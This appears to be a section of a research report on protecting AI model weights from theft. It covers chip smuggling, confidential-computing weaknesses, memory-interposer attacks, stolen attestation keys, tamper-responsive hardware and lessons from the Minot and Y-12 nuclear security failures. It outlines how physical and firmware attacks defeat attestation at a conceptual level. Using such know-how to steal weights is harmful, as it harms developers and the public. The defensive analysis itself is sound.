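China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência* reports that the state news agency Xinhua called the United States a "surveillance empire" in response to the trackers it hid in servers. Security specialists say a location check can work without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. China's suspicion is still understandable, because the secret trackers have made such assurances harder to believe.

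Tracking would add compliance costs, but wider export controls may cost sellers more. O'Gara and colleagues argued in 2025 that reliable location checks could spare third countries from such controls. The licence rule of November 2026 imposed them on five countries, and Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business". It is uncertain whether Washington would relax the rule in return for better tracking. O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to want several layers and to demand extremely high confidence before removing controls.

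Even perfect tracking would not reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent an accelerator in Malaysia that never leaves its rack, which is why the November rules also cover data-centre customers.

### How much smuggling goes undetected?

A lack of known cases is weak evidence that chips aren't being diverted. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Prosecutors now allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China in roughly the weeks around that statement.

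Published totals vary widely with the method used. C4ADS, a research non-profit, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips along smuggling routes. The alleged diversions of April and May 2025 alone were 38 times as large. According to Transformer, the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth had reached China in three months. In Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a US senator's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each. Some of these figures probably cover the same chips, so they can't be added together.

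The overlap could actually help. If two independent searches find a and b networks, with c in common, a standard estimate of the total is:

total ≈ a × b ÷ c

If journalists find ten smuggling networks and prosecutors find eight, including four of the same ones, the estimated total is 20, which leaves six unknown to both. But careless smugglers are easier for both groups to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The public figures don't show which cases overlap, so they don't allow even this rough calculation.

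Random checks would give better evidence. If inspectors chose 300 accelerators at random from everything sold in a region and verified the identity and location of all 300, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent were missing. Neither the seller nor the buyer could be allowed to choose the sample.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that C4ADS linked to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, has been under American and Singaporean investigation over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says Nvidia has "counted every one" of the accelerators Megaspeed deployed. That count would be strong evidence against diversion if the people counting also checked the chips' keys.

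Insiders may know about schemes that no inspection would find. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected because of their information. A large diversion needs brokers, packers and shipping staff, and each would have a reason to report the others.

Small diversions need fewer accomplices and are probably easier to miss. Grunewald says smuggled shipments range from a handful of accelerators to 10,000. Someone who has stolen the weights of a model like Kimi K3 may need only eight servers, far fewer than the 50 or 60 in the shipments prosecutors have described.

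## What protection remains when an attacker holds the hardware?

Someone who steals, seizes or diverts a server can open it, attach instruments and spend months examining it. Guards, walls and egress limits no longer protect a server once it has left the building. The owner then depends on protections inside the machine and whatever they can still do remotely.

### What does confidential computing promise?

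Confidential computing is the main protection of this kind sold today. A processor with this feature can run a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with encrypted memory. The processor encrypts that memory with a key that the server's operating system never has. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. SGX, an older Intel technology, protects part of a single program in a similar way.

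*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia extends the protected area to its accelerators. The hardware encrypts the links between processor and accelerator and between accelerators. A remote checker examines two signed reports, one about the virtual machine and one about the accelerator, and the accelerator releases its session keys only if both are valid. The weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers should then be safe from the server's administrator anywhere in the machine.

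This is useful against a hacker who has taken over the operating system or a dishonest administrator at a keyboard, but the vendors do not promise protection against someone who opens the case. Researchers who build on these products often make the same exception. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about AI models on Intel processors and Nvidia H100s, does not cover attackers who tap the memory or swap the accelerators.

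The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects to the exclusion of physical access, which he calls "exactly the threat model" such products are supposed to cover. The dispute is largely about who runs the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that vendors designed the server versions for data centres whose operators the customer trusts, while many customers buy them to avoid trusting the operator.

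A laboratory with its own guarded building can accept the vendors' version. Sending encrypted weights to a customer's servers, as OPAQUE's standard allows, is riskier because the customer can open those servers at any time.

### Three gaps in Nvidia's Blackwell

The SL5 draft finds two gaps in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators besides the exclusion of physical attacks. The accelerators rely on the server's general-purpose processor for memory isolation and code checks, and they do not stop someone from combining approved operations into a sequence that leaks data.

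Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect themselves. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would block the rest of the server from its memory before decrypting them. It would encrypt any results before restoring access, and it would keep its keys in a separate store that the server cannot read. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, already removes the need to trust the server's processor, but adding new security features to commercial chips takes years. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to approach chip vendors while a design is still at the architecture stage.

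Even a self-protecting accelerator has to decrypt the weights somewhere to compute with them. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and anywhere else that holds unencrypted data, as well as the root of trust.

### What can an attacker get for under $1,000?

In 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

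The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. In simplified form:

encrypted data = E(key, address, data)

While the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats, which can reveal secrets without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this by mixing in a value that changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this protection to increase the memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

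| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | Access to read and change protected memory | An SGX attestation key | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
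| Vendor's reply | Intel: out of scope, though an optional mode can help | Intel: out of scope | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

The cost of equipment used to be a reason not to worry about attackers tapping a server's memory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000, but they did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. That is within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1. Devising the attack took far more expertise than an OC1 attacker has, but Chuang and colleagues think hobbyists could now build the equipment.

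Getting to the server is probably the harder part. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the Battering RAM work was done, cites maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples of who might get access, and says the attack leaves no trace. According to an account Schneier quotes, the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, but the attacker must also have compromised the operating system. The SL5 draft allows guards five minutes to respond to an alarm where sensitive material is in the open, so they might arrive too late even if the alarm worked.

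Intel said its 2021 technical paper had already placed such attacks out of scope, and that it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of security flaws. It recommended an optional memory-integrity mode, available on its newer server processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists some of these processors as affected by the later TEE.fail attack. An integrity check detects changes to memory, so it probably would not stop an attack that only reads it.

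AMD's reply, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigation. AMD and Intel used software to fix BadRAM, an earlier attack that required $10 of equipment according to SecurityWeek. Software will not work here, because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says a proper fix needs new hardware, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update to existing processors could not provide one.

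The vendors are right that they never promised to stop these attacks. But a laboratory choosing a product for its customers' buildings needs to know whether it will withstand attacks there, and the experiments show this more directly than a vendor's list of the attacks its product is meant to stop.

### One stolen key can vouch for other machines

Security degrades gracefully if losing one layer weakens protection by a limited amount and leaves time to respond. Losing an attestation key can be much worse. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key would let any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the data inside.

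Chuang and colleagues took their Intel key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With the key, they could sign a report stating that an unprotected computer was protected. They also ran AI software without protection and passed Nvidia's check by presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They could do this without breaking into the accelerator because they had compromised the part of the system that was supposed to connect it to the right server.

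A key broker that relied on those reports could send the decryption key for a model's weights to the attacker. The developer could reduce this risk by encrypting that key so that only one particular accelerator could decrypt it. A borrowed report would then be useless without that accelerator, though an attacker who had extracted the accelerator's own key could still recover the decryption key.

If the broker accepts any genuine processor of a certain type, an attacker can buy one, extract its key at home and use it to request the weights without going near the laboratory. Restricting the broker to named machines makes this much harder. If each accepted machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having its key stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 0.6 per cent for 64 machines and about 63 per cent for 10,000. If the broker accepts every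 processor on the open market, a theft is close to certain, because the attacker can choose one and work on it undisturbed.

The damage also depends on which secrets each machine stores. Chuang and colleagues attacked one computer in Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private. Every validating computer shared a master key, so breaking into one exposed the whole network's secrets. A laboratory that encrypts the weights at every site with the same key has the same weakness.

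### How much can revocation undo?

The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key by adding the chip's certificate to a public list. Anyone checking an attestation is supposed to reject certificates on that list. The chip may still work, but a broker that checks the list will not send it any more keys.

Revocation works best after an ordinary theft, because the owner can see from the empty rack slot which identities to cancel. It is much weaker when someone copies a key during a maintenance visit and leaves the machine in place, because the owner doesn't know there is anything to revoke. Even prompt revocation only affects future requests. If the broker has already released the weights to an impostor machine, the attacker keeps them.

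AMD has another remedy, which is to give each version of its firmware a different signing key. The chip calculates these keys from a root seed, a secret number fixed in the hardware. Leaving out some detail, the calculation is:

seed for version i − 1 = hash(seed for version i)

A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The chip starts with the seed for version 255 and hashes each seed to get the one for the version below, so someone who steals the seed for version 10 can calculate the seeds for versions 9 to 0 but not the one for version 11. AMD can release version 11 to fix the flaw, and customers can then refuse reports from older versions.

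Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. This let them forge a valid attestation report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet. They used only software and administrator access to the server, so AMD cannot call this a physical attack. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile administrator.

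The first part of their attack built on a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. Shen and Qin reported this part to AMD in January 2026, and AMD published a security brief after an embargo that ended in May. They reported the seed theft separately in April. They have published working code, so repeating the attack takes less skill than devising it.

The result applies to Milan and does not show that later generations have the same flaw. For Milan, though, a recent version number is no longer good evidence that the machine is safe. A developer could stop accepting Milan processors, or accept only those whose whereabouts and history it knows.

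Several proposals try to establish whose hands a machine is in:

- Users can keep an allow-list of processors that they know are in secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing this or checking that machines are in a trusted cloud.
- Intel says the owner of a server can show which machines it controls by identifying their platform certificates during attestation.
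- *TEE Anchor* proposes an endorsement from the organisation that operates the machine.

All of these move some trust from the chip to a guarded building and the people who run it. This helps because an attacker has to reach a particular machine instead of buying one. It does not help if someone inside the building copies an approved machine's key, which could defeat both attestation and a location test based on reply times.

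### Cases that erase their own secrets

Banks and governments have long kept encryption keys in hardware security modules, small computers in protective cases. The US standard for such equipment, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Their physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or similar features that show tampering |
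| 3 | A strong case, with circuits that erase unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors that detect intrusion from any direction and erase unprotected keys at once, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

An attacker who drills through the side of a Level 3 device might not trigger the switch on its door, but a Level 4 device should react to the drilling. Level 2 protection is more like the seals on a crate, and Johnston and Warner could defeat most of those seals within minutes.

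The SL5 draft requires Level 3 for the encryptors between buildings. For accelerators, it calls for "comprehensive tamper protection", possibly including automatic erasure, but specifies no level and leaves the method to each laboratory. This is understandable because sensors are much easier to wrap around a device that holds a few keys than around an accelerator.

Heat is one reason the case is hard to seal. A modern accelerator can use about a kilowatt of power, nearly all of which becomes heat that has to leave the case. Coolant pipes, power lines and network cables all need openings, and an attacker could insert a probe through any opening.

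False alarms would also make it expensive to destroy an accelerator whenever its alarm goes off. If a laboratory had 10,000 protected accelerators and each raised a false alarm once a century, it would have about 100 false alarms a year. Destroying a $69,000 accelerator each time would cost nearly $7 million a year. Erasing temporary keys instead would cost far less, because the laboratory could inspect the machine and load the weights again.

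Mehmet (2025), in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, argues that erasing keys may not be enough, because an adversary with enough time can still examine the chip. He proposes destroying the chip with a small commercial detonator that costs about $9. A factory could fit the detonator before shipment so that it protects the chip throughout the journey.

In eight tests, the explosive clearly destroyed the chip four times, knocked it loose once, and left it intact or had little clear effect three times. The outcome depended heavily on the arrangement, which casts some doubt on the talk's claim that the method is ready for immediate use. The testers also set off the explosive deliberately, so the tests did not show that a sensor could recognise an attack in time.

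Safety is an even bigger obstacle to putting explosives in servers. Mehmet lists permits, training, containment and shipping approval among the problems to solve. A laboratory would have to persuade airlines to carry the servers and persuade technicians to repair them. Erasing keys and cutting the power seems a much better first response for protecting weights, though it would leave a thief with a usable accelerator.

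### flexHEG's sealed enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a broader design, which comes from research on verifying how developers use their chips. The design, called flexHEG, would let a developer prove that it was following certain rules without revealing its models. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

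FlexHEG has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks that the rules are followed, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering. In the most robust version, data going to and from the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can then block or encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this by modifying the network card, which outside companies might be able to do without the chipmaker's help.

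If an inspector only wants to know whether a developer has broken the rules, it is enough for the enclosure to show tampering. To enforce rules on future use, the enclosure must disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass them. Protecting weights also requires disabling the accelerator in time, because an attacker who has copied the weights still has them after the tampering is discovered.

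Petrie and Aarne set out 25 design goals, many of which concern ordinary running costs. The enclosure has to fit standard racks, work with air or liquid cooling, and avoid frequent false alarms. They guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical conditions, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong support from senior leaders.

They also wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. Building it into the chips would take much longer. They estimate one to four years to change the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier. If manufacturers had begun in April 2025, when the report came out, the change would be complete between late 2028 and early 2033.

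Adding parts to existing accelerators would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to separate those parts from the chip. Firmware changes would be quicker still, but they rely on the chip's existing, limited physical security. Petrie and Aarne listed both the tamper-evident enclosure and a trustworthy guarantee processor as projects for future research, so flexHEG was still a plan in 2025. O'Gara and colleagues also treat protection against tampering by states as an open challenge for all designs of this kind.

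### A sealed module for the weights

The secure weight module would apply the same idea to model weights. In its strongest form, it would store the weights and do all the calculations with them inside one sealed boundary. Users could send questions and get answers, but nobody, including the owner's technicians, could read the weights.

Taken together, the requirements in the SL5 draft suggest what such a module would contain:

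- accelerators and enough memory for the weights
- a root of trust and a separate store for keys
- encrypted links to any other modules that hold parts of the same model
- sensors around the boundary, with a battery in case the power fails
- a narrow channel for questions and answers

The designers would have to decide how large to make each module. If every accelerator had its own boundary, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need at least 64 modules at the recommended scale, all exchanging encrypted data quickly enough to work as one computer. If a single boundary enclosed all 64 accelerators, the links would be easier to protect but repairs would be harder. If each accelerator had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the 64 would fail in that time. The owner would therefore need either enough spare capacity to keep the module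 closed or a secure way to repair it.

A technician can repair the module without exposing the weights if the module erases them before anyone opens it. But the technician could still leave an altered part inside, so the owner would have to check the module again before reloading the weights. The module would also need an egress limit, because an attacker who found a flaw in its software might be able to send the weights out through the answer channel without touching the case.

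### How highly do experts rate these ideas?

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed industry leaders, officials and other specialists, then held a workshop to rank possible projects. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first in importance, confidential computing fourth and the secure weight module eighth.

The physical attacks of 2025 don't contradict confidential computing's high ranking, because most hackers never touch the servers they break into. The module would address some of what confidential computing leaves out. Gekker and colleagues describe it as something to "design and build", so the ranking is evidence that experts want one, not that it would work. Participants placed neither project among the six most cost-effective.

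The study drew on just over 20 people, so one or two different participants could have changed the order, and the gap between fourth and eighth place may mean very little.

Gekker and two other authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI laboratories. Its staff also helped design the interviews and workshop. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses that both companies could profit from some of its recommendations, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The recommendations closest to Irregular's business are those on testing, auditing, standards and public-private investment, so the conflict seems less serious for the two hardware projects.

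The overlap in people may matter more. Gekker and two of his co-authors, Omer Nevo and Vijay Bolina, also appear in the acknowledgments of the SL5 draft, which recommends similar hardware. So the ranking and the draft are not independent endorsements.

### Stolen, seized or returned

The remaining protection depends on whether the server was on when the attacker got hold of it and whether the owner wants it back.

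| Protection | Stolen while switched off | Seized while running | Returned after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted drives, with the key kept elsewhere | Strong | Weak while the key is in use | Strong until the owner releases the key again |
| Loss of working memory | Strong once the memory has faded | Works only if the power goes off | Does not remove altered parts |
| Confidential computing | Has little left to protect | Helps against software attacks, weak against physical ones | The owner can no longer rely on it |
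| Attestation | A thief may extract the key | A thief may extract the key | May pass on an altered machine |
| Revocation | Strong if the owner acts quickly | Blocks new keys but leaves loaded weights | Strong if the owner never restores the old identity |
| Tamper response | Can erase stored keys while its battery lasts | Can erase keys and cut the power | May reveal that someone opened the machine |

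A server that was **switched off** should hold no readable weights if its drives are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. But if the server can fetch or release that key automatically when it starts, a thief may only have to turn it on. The key broker should therefore refuse to give the key to a machine that is outside its assigned location.

A short PIN protects a stolen server less well than keeping the key elsewhere. Some computers store a secret that a PIN unlocks and rely on hardware to limit the number of guesses. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a custom circuit board that attacks the counters Intel and AMD systems use to stop someone from restoring an earlier state. A thief who can restore the state from before the wrong guesses can keep guessing, and a six-digit PIN has only a million possibilities. The demonstration used a laptop mainboard, so it does not prove that any AI server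 is vulnerable. A laboratory can still avoid the problem by using a full-length key that never travels with the server.

A server seized **while running** is the most dangerous of the three for weights, because the unencrypted weights are already in its accelerators. The attacker would normally have to switch it off to fit an interposer to its memory, which would clear the working memory and force the server to request the key from the broker again. A broker in another building that refuses any request after an unexplained restart adds a layer of protection separate from the chip, as long as the attackers cannot also give the broker orders.

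An attacker who keeps the power on may be able to query the model, look for a software flaw or probe the accelerators directly. The owner can revoke the machine's identity, but that does not remove weights it has already loaded. A switch that cuts the power when someone opens or moves the rack would be a useful precaution. A false alarm would require only a restart, and the switch does not depend on the chipmaker.

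A server that comes back after tampering can be harder to deal with than one that never returns. The attacker may have left an interposer or another altered part inside, which a careful inspection might find. But the attacker may also have copied the attestation key and then removed their equipment. The server could then be in perfect condition while its identity is still compromised, and neither inspecting it nor reinstalling the software would fix that.

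The owner should revoke the server's old identity and replace every chip whose key the attacker could have reached. If that includes the accelerators, replacing them may cost nearly as much as a new server. A cheaper choice is to use the old server only for work that involves no secret weights or keys, on a network where it cannot reach the machines that hold them.

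## How is the whole system tested, and does it degrade gracefully?

A laboratory can measure how gracefully its security degrades by removing one layer, sending mock attackers against the rest and recording:

- how much the attack costs
- how long it takes
- how often it succeeds
- how soon the defenders notice
- how long they take to stop the attack and restore the missing layer

The testers then put the layer back and remove a different one. They can do this in a replica of a weight enclave that holds a worthless model, so that a successful attack exposes no valuable weights.

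An estimate of how long a theft would take is useful mainly when compared with how long defenders need to stop it. In the earlier example of a capped link, a theft takes about 230 days while a verifier checks the model's answers, but only 28 hours if the verifier is down. A security team that notices the theft and cuts the link within eight hours can tolerate a temporary verifier outage. If the verifier is down and nobody reads the alerts over a weekend, the thief has time to finish.

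### Switching a layer off or defeating it

For two layers, A and B, the chance that an attacker gets through both is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

A test with A removed should measure the last term, but the result depends on how the testers remove it. In the earlier example, two layers each fail 10 per cent of the time, and a dishonest administrator causes half of each layer's failures. If the testers switch A off and send ordinary attacks against B, B fails 10 per cent of the time, but in real attacks that have already defeated A, B fails about 53 per cent of the time, because the administrator often caused both failures.

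Switching a layer off doesn't show whether whatever defeats that layer would also defeat others. To find that out, testers have to defeat the layer as an attacker would, for example by using an administrator's login, and check what else that login gives access to.

### Three sensors, two chances

Nuclear security planners use path analysis to estimate whether guards can stop an intruder. They map each route to the target, estimate how long each barrier would delay the intruder, and add up the delay remaining after each possible alarm. An alarm counts only if the guards can still arrive before the intruder finishes.

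Suppose a thief who wants a drive full of weights needs 2 minutes to get through a fence, 6 to get through a wall and 4 to open a vault. A sensor raises the alarm when the thief starts on each barrier, and the guards take 5 minutes to arrive.

| Alarm sounds at | Time the thief still needs | When the guards arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The fence | 12 minutes | 7 minutes early |
| The wall | 10 minutes | 5 minutes early |
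| The vault | 4 minutes | 1 minute late |

The company can still stop the theft if any one sensor fails, but not if both the fence and wall sensors fail, because the vault alarm comes too late. The vault sensor may still help the police afterwards.

If each working sensor notices the thief 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the effect of various failures looks like this:

| What has gone wrong | Chance of an alarm in time |
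|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% |
| The vault sensor is broken | 99% |
| Someone has left the fence or the vault open | 99% |
| The fence sensor or the wall sensor is broken | 90% |
| Someone has left a door in the wall open | 90% |
| The guards take 11 minutes | 90% |
| The fence and wall sensors are both broken | 0% |
| The guards take 13 minutes | 0% |

One broken sensor raises the thief's chance of success from 1 per cent to at most 10 per cent. A slow response can do more damage, because all three sensors are useless if the guards take 13 minutes.

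The response time has to include the time spent deciding whether the alarm is real. If an operator takes six minutes to decide and the guards need another five to arrive, the total is 11 minutes. The SL5 draft allows a 15-minute response where staff lock sensitive material away. With a 15-minute response, this building would fail even if every sensor worked, so the locked container would have to delay the thief for at least another three minutes.

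Path analysis is only as accurate as its estimates of delay and detection. A thief with better tools may get through the wall in one minute instead of six, and an employee with a valid pass may not set off an alarm at all.

### Should a broken layer stop the work?

When a fail-open encryptor breaks, it lets traffic through unencrypted, so a spy may only have to break the device to read the data. A fail-closed encryptor blocks all traffic when it breaks, so a saboteur can use it to halt the laboratory's work. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect availability as well as secrecy, so both kinds of failure are a problem for them.

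The draft does not specify the backup arrangement for a link's two encryptors, so the table compares four possibilities. The table assumes that each encryptor is out of service 0.1 per cent of the time, that breakdowns are independent and that any switchover is instant.

| Arrangement | Link down each year | Time each year with only one encryptor protecting the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two in series, stop if either breaks | 18 hours | None |
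| Two in series, bypass one if it breaks | 30 seconds | 18 hours |
| Two pairs, switch to the spare pair if either encryptor breaks | 2 minutes | None |
| Three in series, bypass one if it breaks | 1.5 minutes | None |

In theory, a spare pair or a third encryptor would almost eliminate the outages without weakening the encryption, but one bad software update could stop both pairs. The three-encryptor design needs a bypass control, and anyone who takes over that control might be able to bypass more than one device. The US government standard the draft builds on also warns that more varied equipment adds complexity, which can lead to setup mistakes.

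Sensors can't fail closed by themselves. When a camera breaks, people can still walk past it. The owner has to close the area, post a guard or accept the gap in coverage.

Dual authorization is also awkward in emergencies, and the same government standard advises organisations to consider the risks of using it where public safety needs an immediate response. A sensible compromise would let one person cut a link but require two to reconnect it. A false alarm would then interrupt work for a while, but a lone insider still couldn't open a route for moving the weights out.

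### What can each kind of test show?

No single method measures everything on the list at the start of this section, so a laboratory needs several.

| Method | What happens | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component certification | A testing laboratory checks one device against a standard | Whether the device has the required features | Bad installation, and flaws shared with other layers |
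| Penetration test | Hired attackers look for a way in, within agreed limits | That at least one route works | Routes outside the limits or beyond the team's skill |
| Assumed-breach exercise | Mock attackers start inside, for example with a stolen login | How the inner layers perform once the outer ones have failed | How hard it was to get inside |
| Exfiltration drill | Staff try to send a dummy file out of the enclave | How much leaves before someone stops it | Routes nobody tried |
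| Path analysis | Planners add up delays and alarms along each route | The weakest route they know of | Shortcuts nobody thought of |
| Tabletop exercise | Managers talk through an imaginary incident | Confusion about who decides what | Whether equipment works and people do as they say |

Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires exfiltration tests but lets each laboratory decide how often to run them. A file of random data as large as the weights would make a good dummy, because it looks much like encrypted weights and does no harm if it escapes. A drill that also times the response is more useful than one that only checks whether the cap works.

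A penetration test that finds a way in proves that the way exists. A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If 20 attempted attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row. Nobody will pay for that many, and these figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. Assumed-breach exercises avoid part of the problem by testing inner layers one at a time, since attacks on a single layer should succeed often enough for a modest number of attempts to be informative.

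### Four checks at Minot

The best public evidence about how layers of security fail together comes from official inquiries into nuclear security. In 2007, an American crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles by mistake from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the Pentagon, traces the mistake to a change of plan.

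Minot was supposed to send two racks of six cruise missiles each, without warheads. Staff decided to swap one rack for another whose parts were closer to expiring. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work, so one of the racks the crews collected still had its warheads.

Four groups should then have checked what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the store, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. The crew at the store didn't check properly, and the other three groups didn't follow the procedure either. The checks were far from independent, because all four groups probably believed the missiles carried no warheads.

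The Defense Science Board also found older weaknesses that made the mistake easier:

- Minot kept armed and unarmed missiles in the same building, although they look identical from outside.
- Crews had once marked unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones. By 2007, the marking had shrunk to a sheet of paper somewhere on the rack.
- The Air Force had stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands, though it still did so for the warheads of long-range missiles.
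- To save time, crews were connecting the tow vehicle while the initial check, which should take about 45 minutes, was still under way.

Other crews were also confused about the rules, and some didn't think "verify" meant looking at the missile. This suggests the checks had been weak for some time and the change of plan only exposed the weakness.

A crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads after the flight. A check that late would help a lot with a shipment of chips, since the owner could start looking for a missing crate or reject an altered machine. It would help much less with copied weights, because nobody can take the copies back.

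### Six months without a camera

On 28 July 2012, three trespassers, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and defaced the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the United States.

The US Energy Department's Office of Inspector General described "multiple system failures on several levels" in its *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

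| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fences | The trespassers cut through three around the building |
| Alarms | Several went off, but nobody sent an officer promptly |
| Fixed camera | It had been out of service for about six months |
| Movable camera | It showed the trespassers, but the officer using it didn't notice them |
| Guard near the site of an alarm | The guard silenced it without looking outside |
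| Patrols | The security contractor had ended nightly interior patrols and reduced others after budget pressure |
| Responding officer | The officer stayed in the car on the phone and noticed the trespassers only when they walked up |

The sensors had detected the trespassers, but the people responsible for responding didn't take the alarms seriously. A senior official thought that false alarms and too many stopgap measures may have made the guards complacent. Officers heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance, because workers often turned up at night without warning. This habit of explaining away warnings was a shared cause of failure that could weaken alarms, cameras and guards together. It wasn't the only problem, because the site had also left out a planned barrier during construction, and officials disagreed about whether the reason was money.

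When a device broke, Y-12 typically sent guards to look at the area instead. That can work for one broken camera, but the same guards were covering for many devices, so each new breakdown added to their work and made the site more dependent on them. Federal officials said they couldn't force the contractor to make repairs while stopgap measures were in place. One said costs could leave equipment unrepaired and make such measures permanent.

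Of two broken cameras discussed at a congressional hearing, one only needed switching on and the other took 24 hours to fix, according to AIP's *Tough Questions on Weapons Lab Security Breach at House Hearing*. Y-12 was therefore much worse at recovering from broken cameras than the equipment required.

Officials at Y-12 received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the failures. A simple path analysis, repeated whenever the list changed, might have shown that a route had lost too many layers. Responsibility was also split between one contractor that managed the equipment and another that managed the guards. Putting different people in charge of different layers makes it harder for one traitor to defeat them all, but Y-12 shows that somebody still has to be responsible for the whole system.

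### Tests that missed the problem

Both sites had passed inspections. At Minot, inspectors did not notice that crews had been simplifying the procedure, and an inspection sometimes involved preparing only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's review, told senators that the inspections had become too limited to demonstrate readiness (*Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

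In May 2012, two months before the break-in at Y-12, a review concluded that the site's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. This was probably correct, since the alarms did go off in July, but the reviewers had examined only the alarm system and not whether anyone would respond. Routine testing of some equipment was even narrower, because staff checked only that a device was sending a signal and not whether all its features worked. One feature that had stopped working would probably have revealed the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone.

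Much of the favourable information about Y-12 also came from its contractors' self-assessments. The SL5 draft has a similar weakness, because it lets a laboratory's own security chief certify the building.

People can also learn what is in a test before they take it. A month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of a test for Y-12's guards in a patrol vehicle, the day before some guards were due to take it, and officials rewrote the test (DOE Office of Inspector General). The test and its answers had reached many employees, including captains and lieutenants. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat but doubted the testimony of contractors who denied intending to, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). A 2004 inquiry had looked into similar problems in exercises there.

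Minot and Y-12 mainly lacked tests that followed a whole task from beginning to end. More inspections aren't necessarily the answer. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that, more than three years after Minot, another Defense Science Board review found progress but recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

New equipment needs such tests too. When Y-12 upgraded its security, it kept old sensors and wiring cabinets that weren't fully compatible with the new system. False alarms rose significantly, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2015). They were one of the suspected causes of the 2012 failure.

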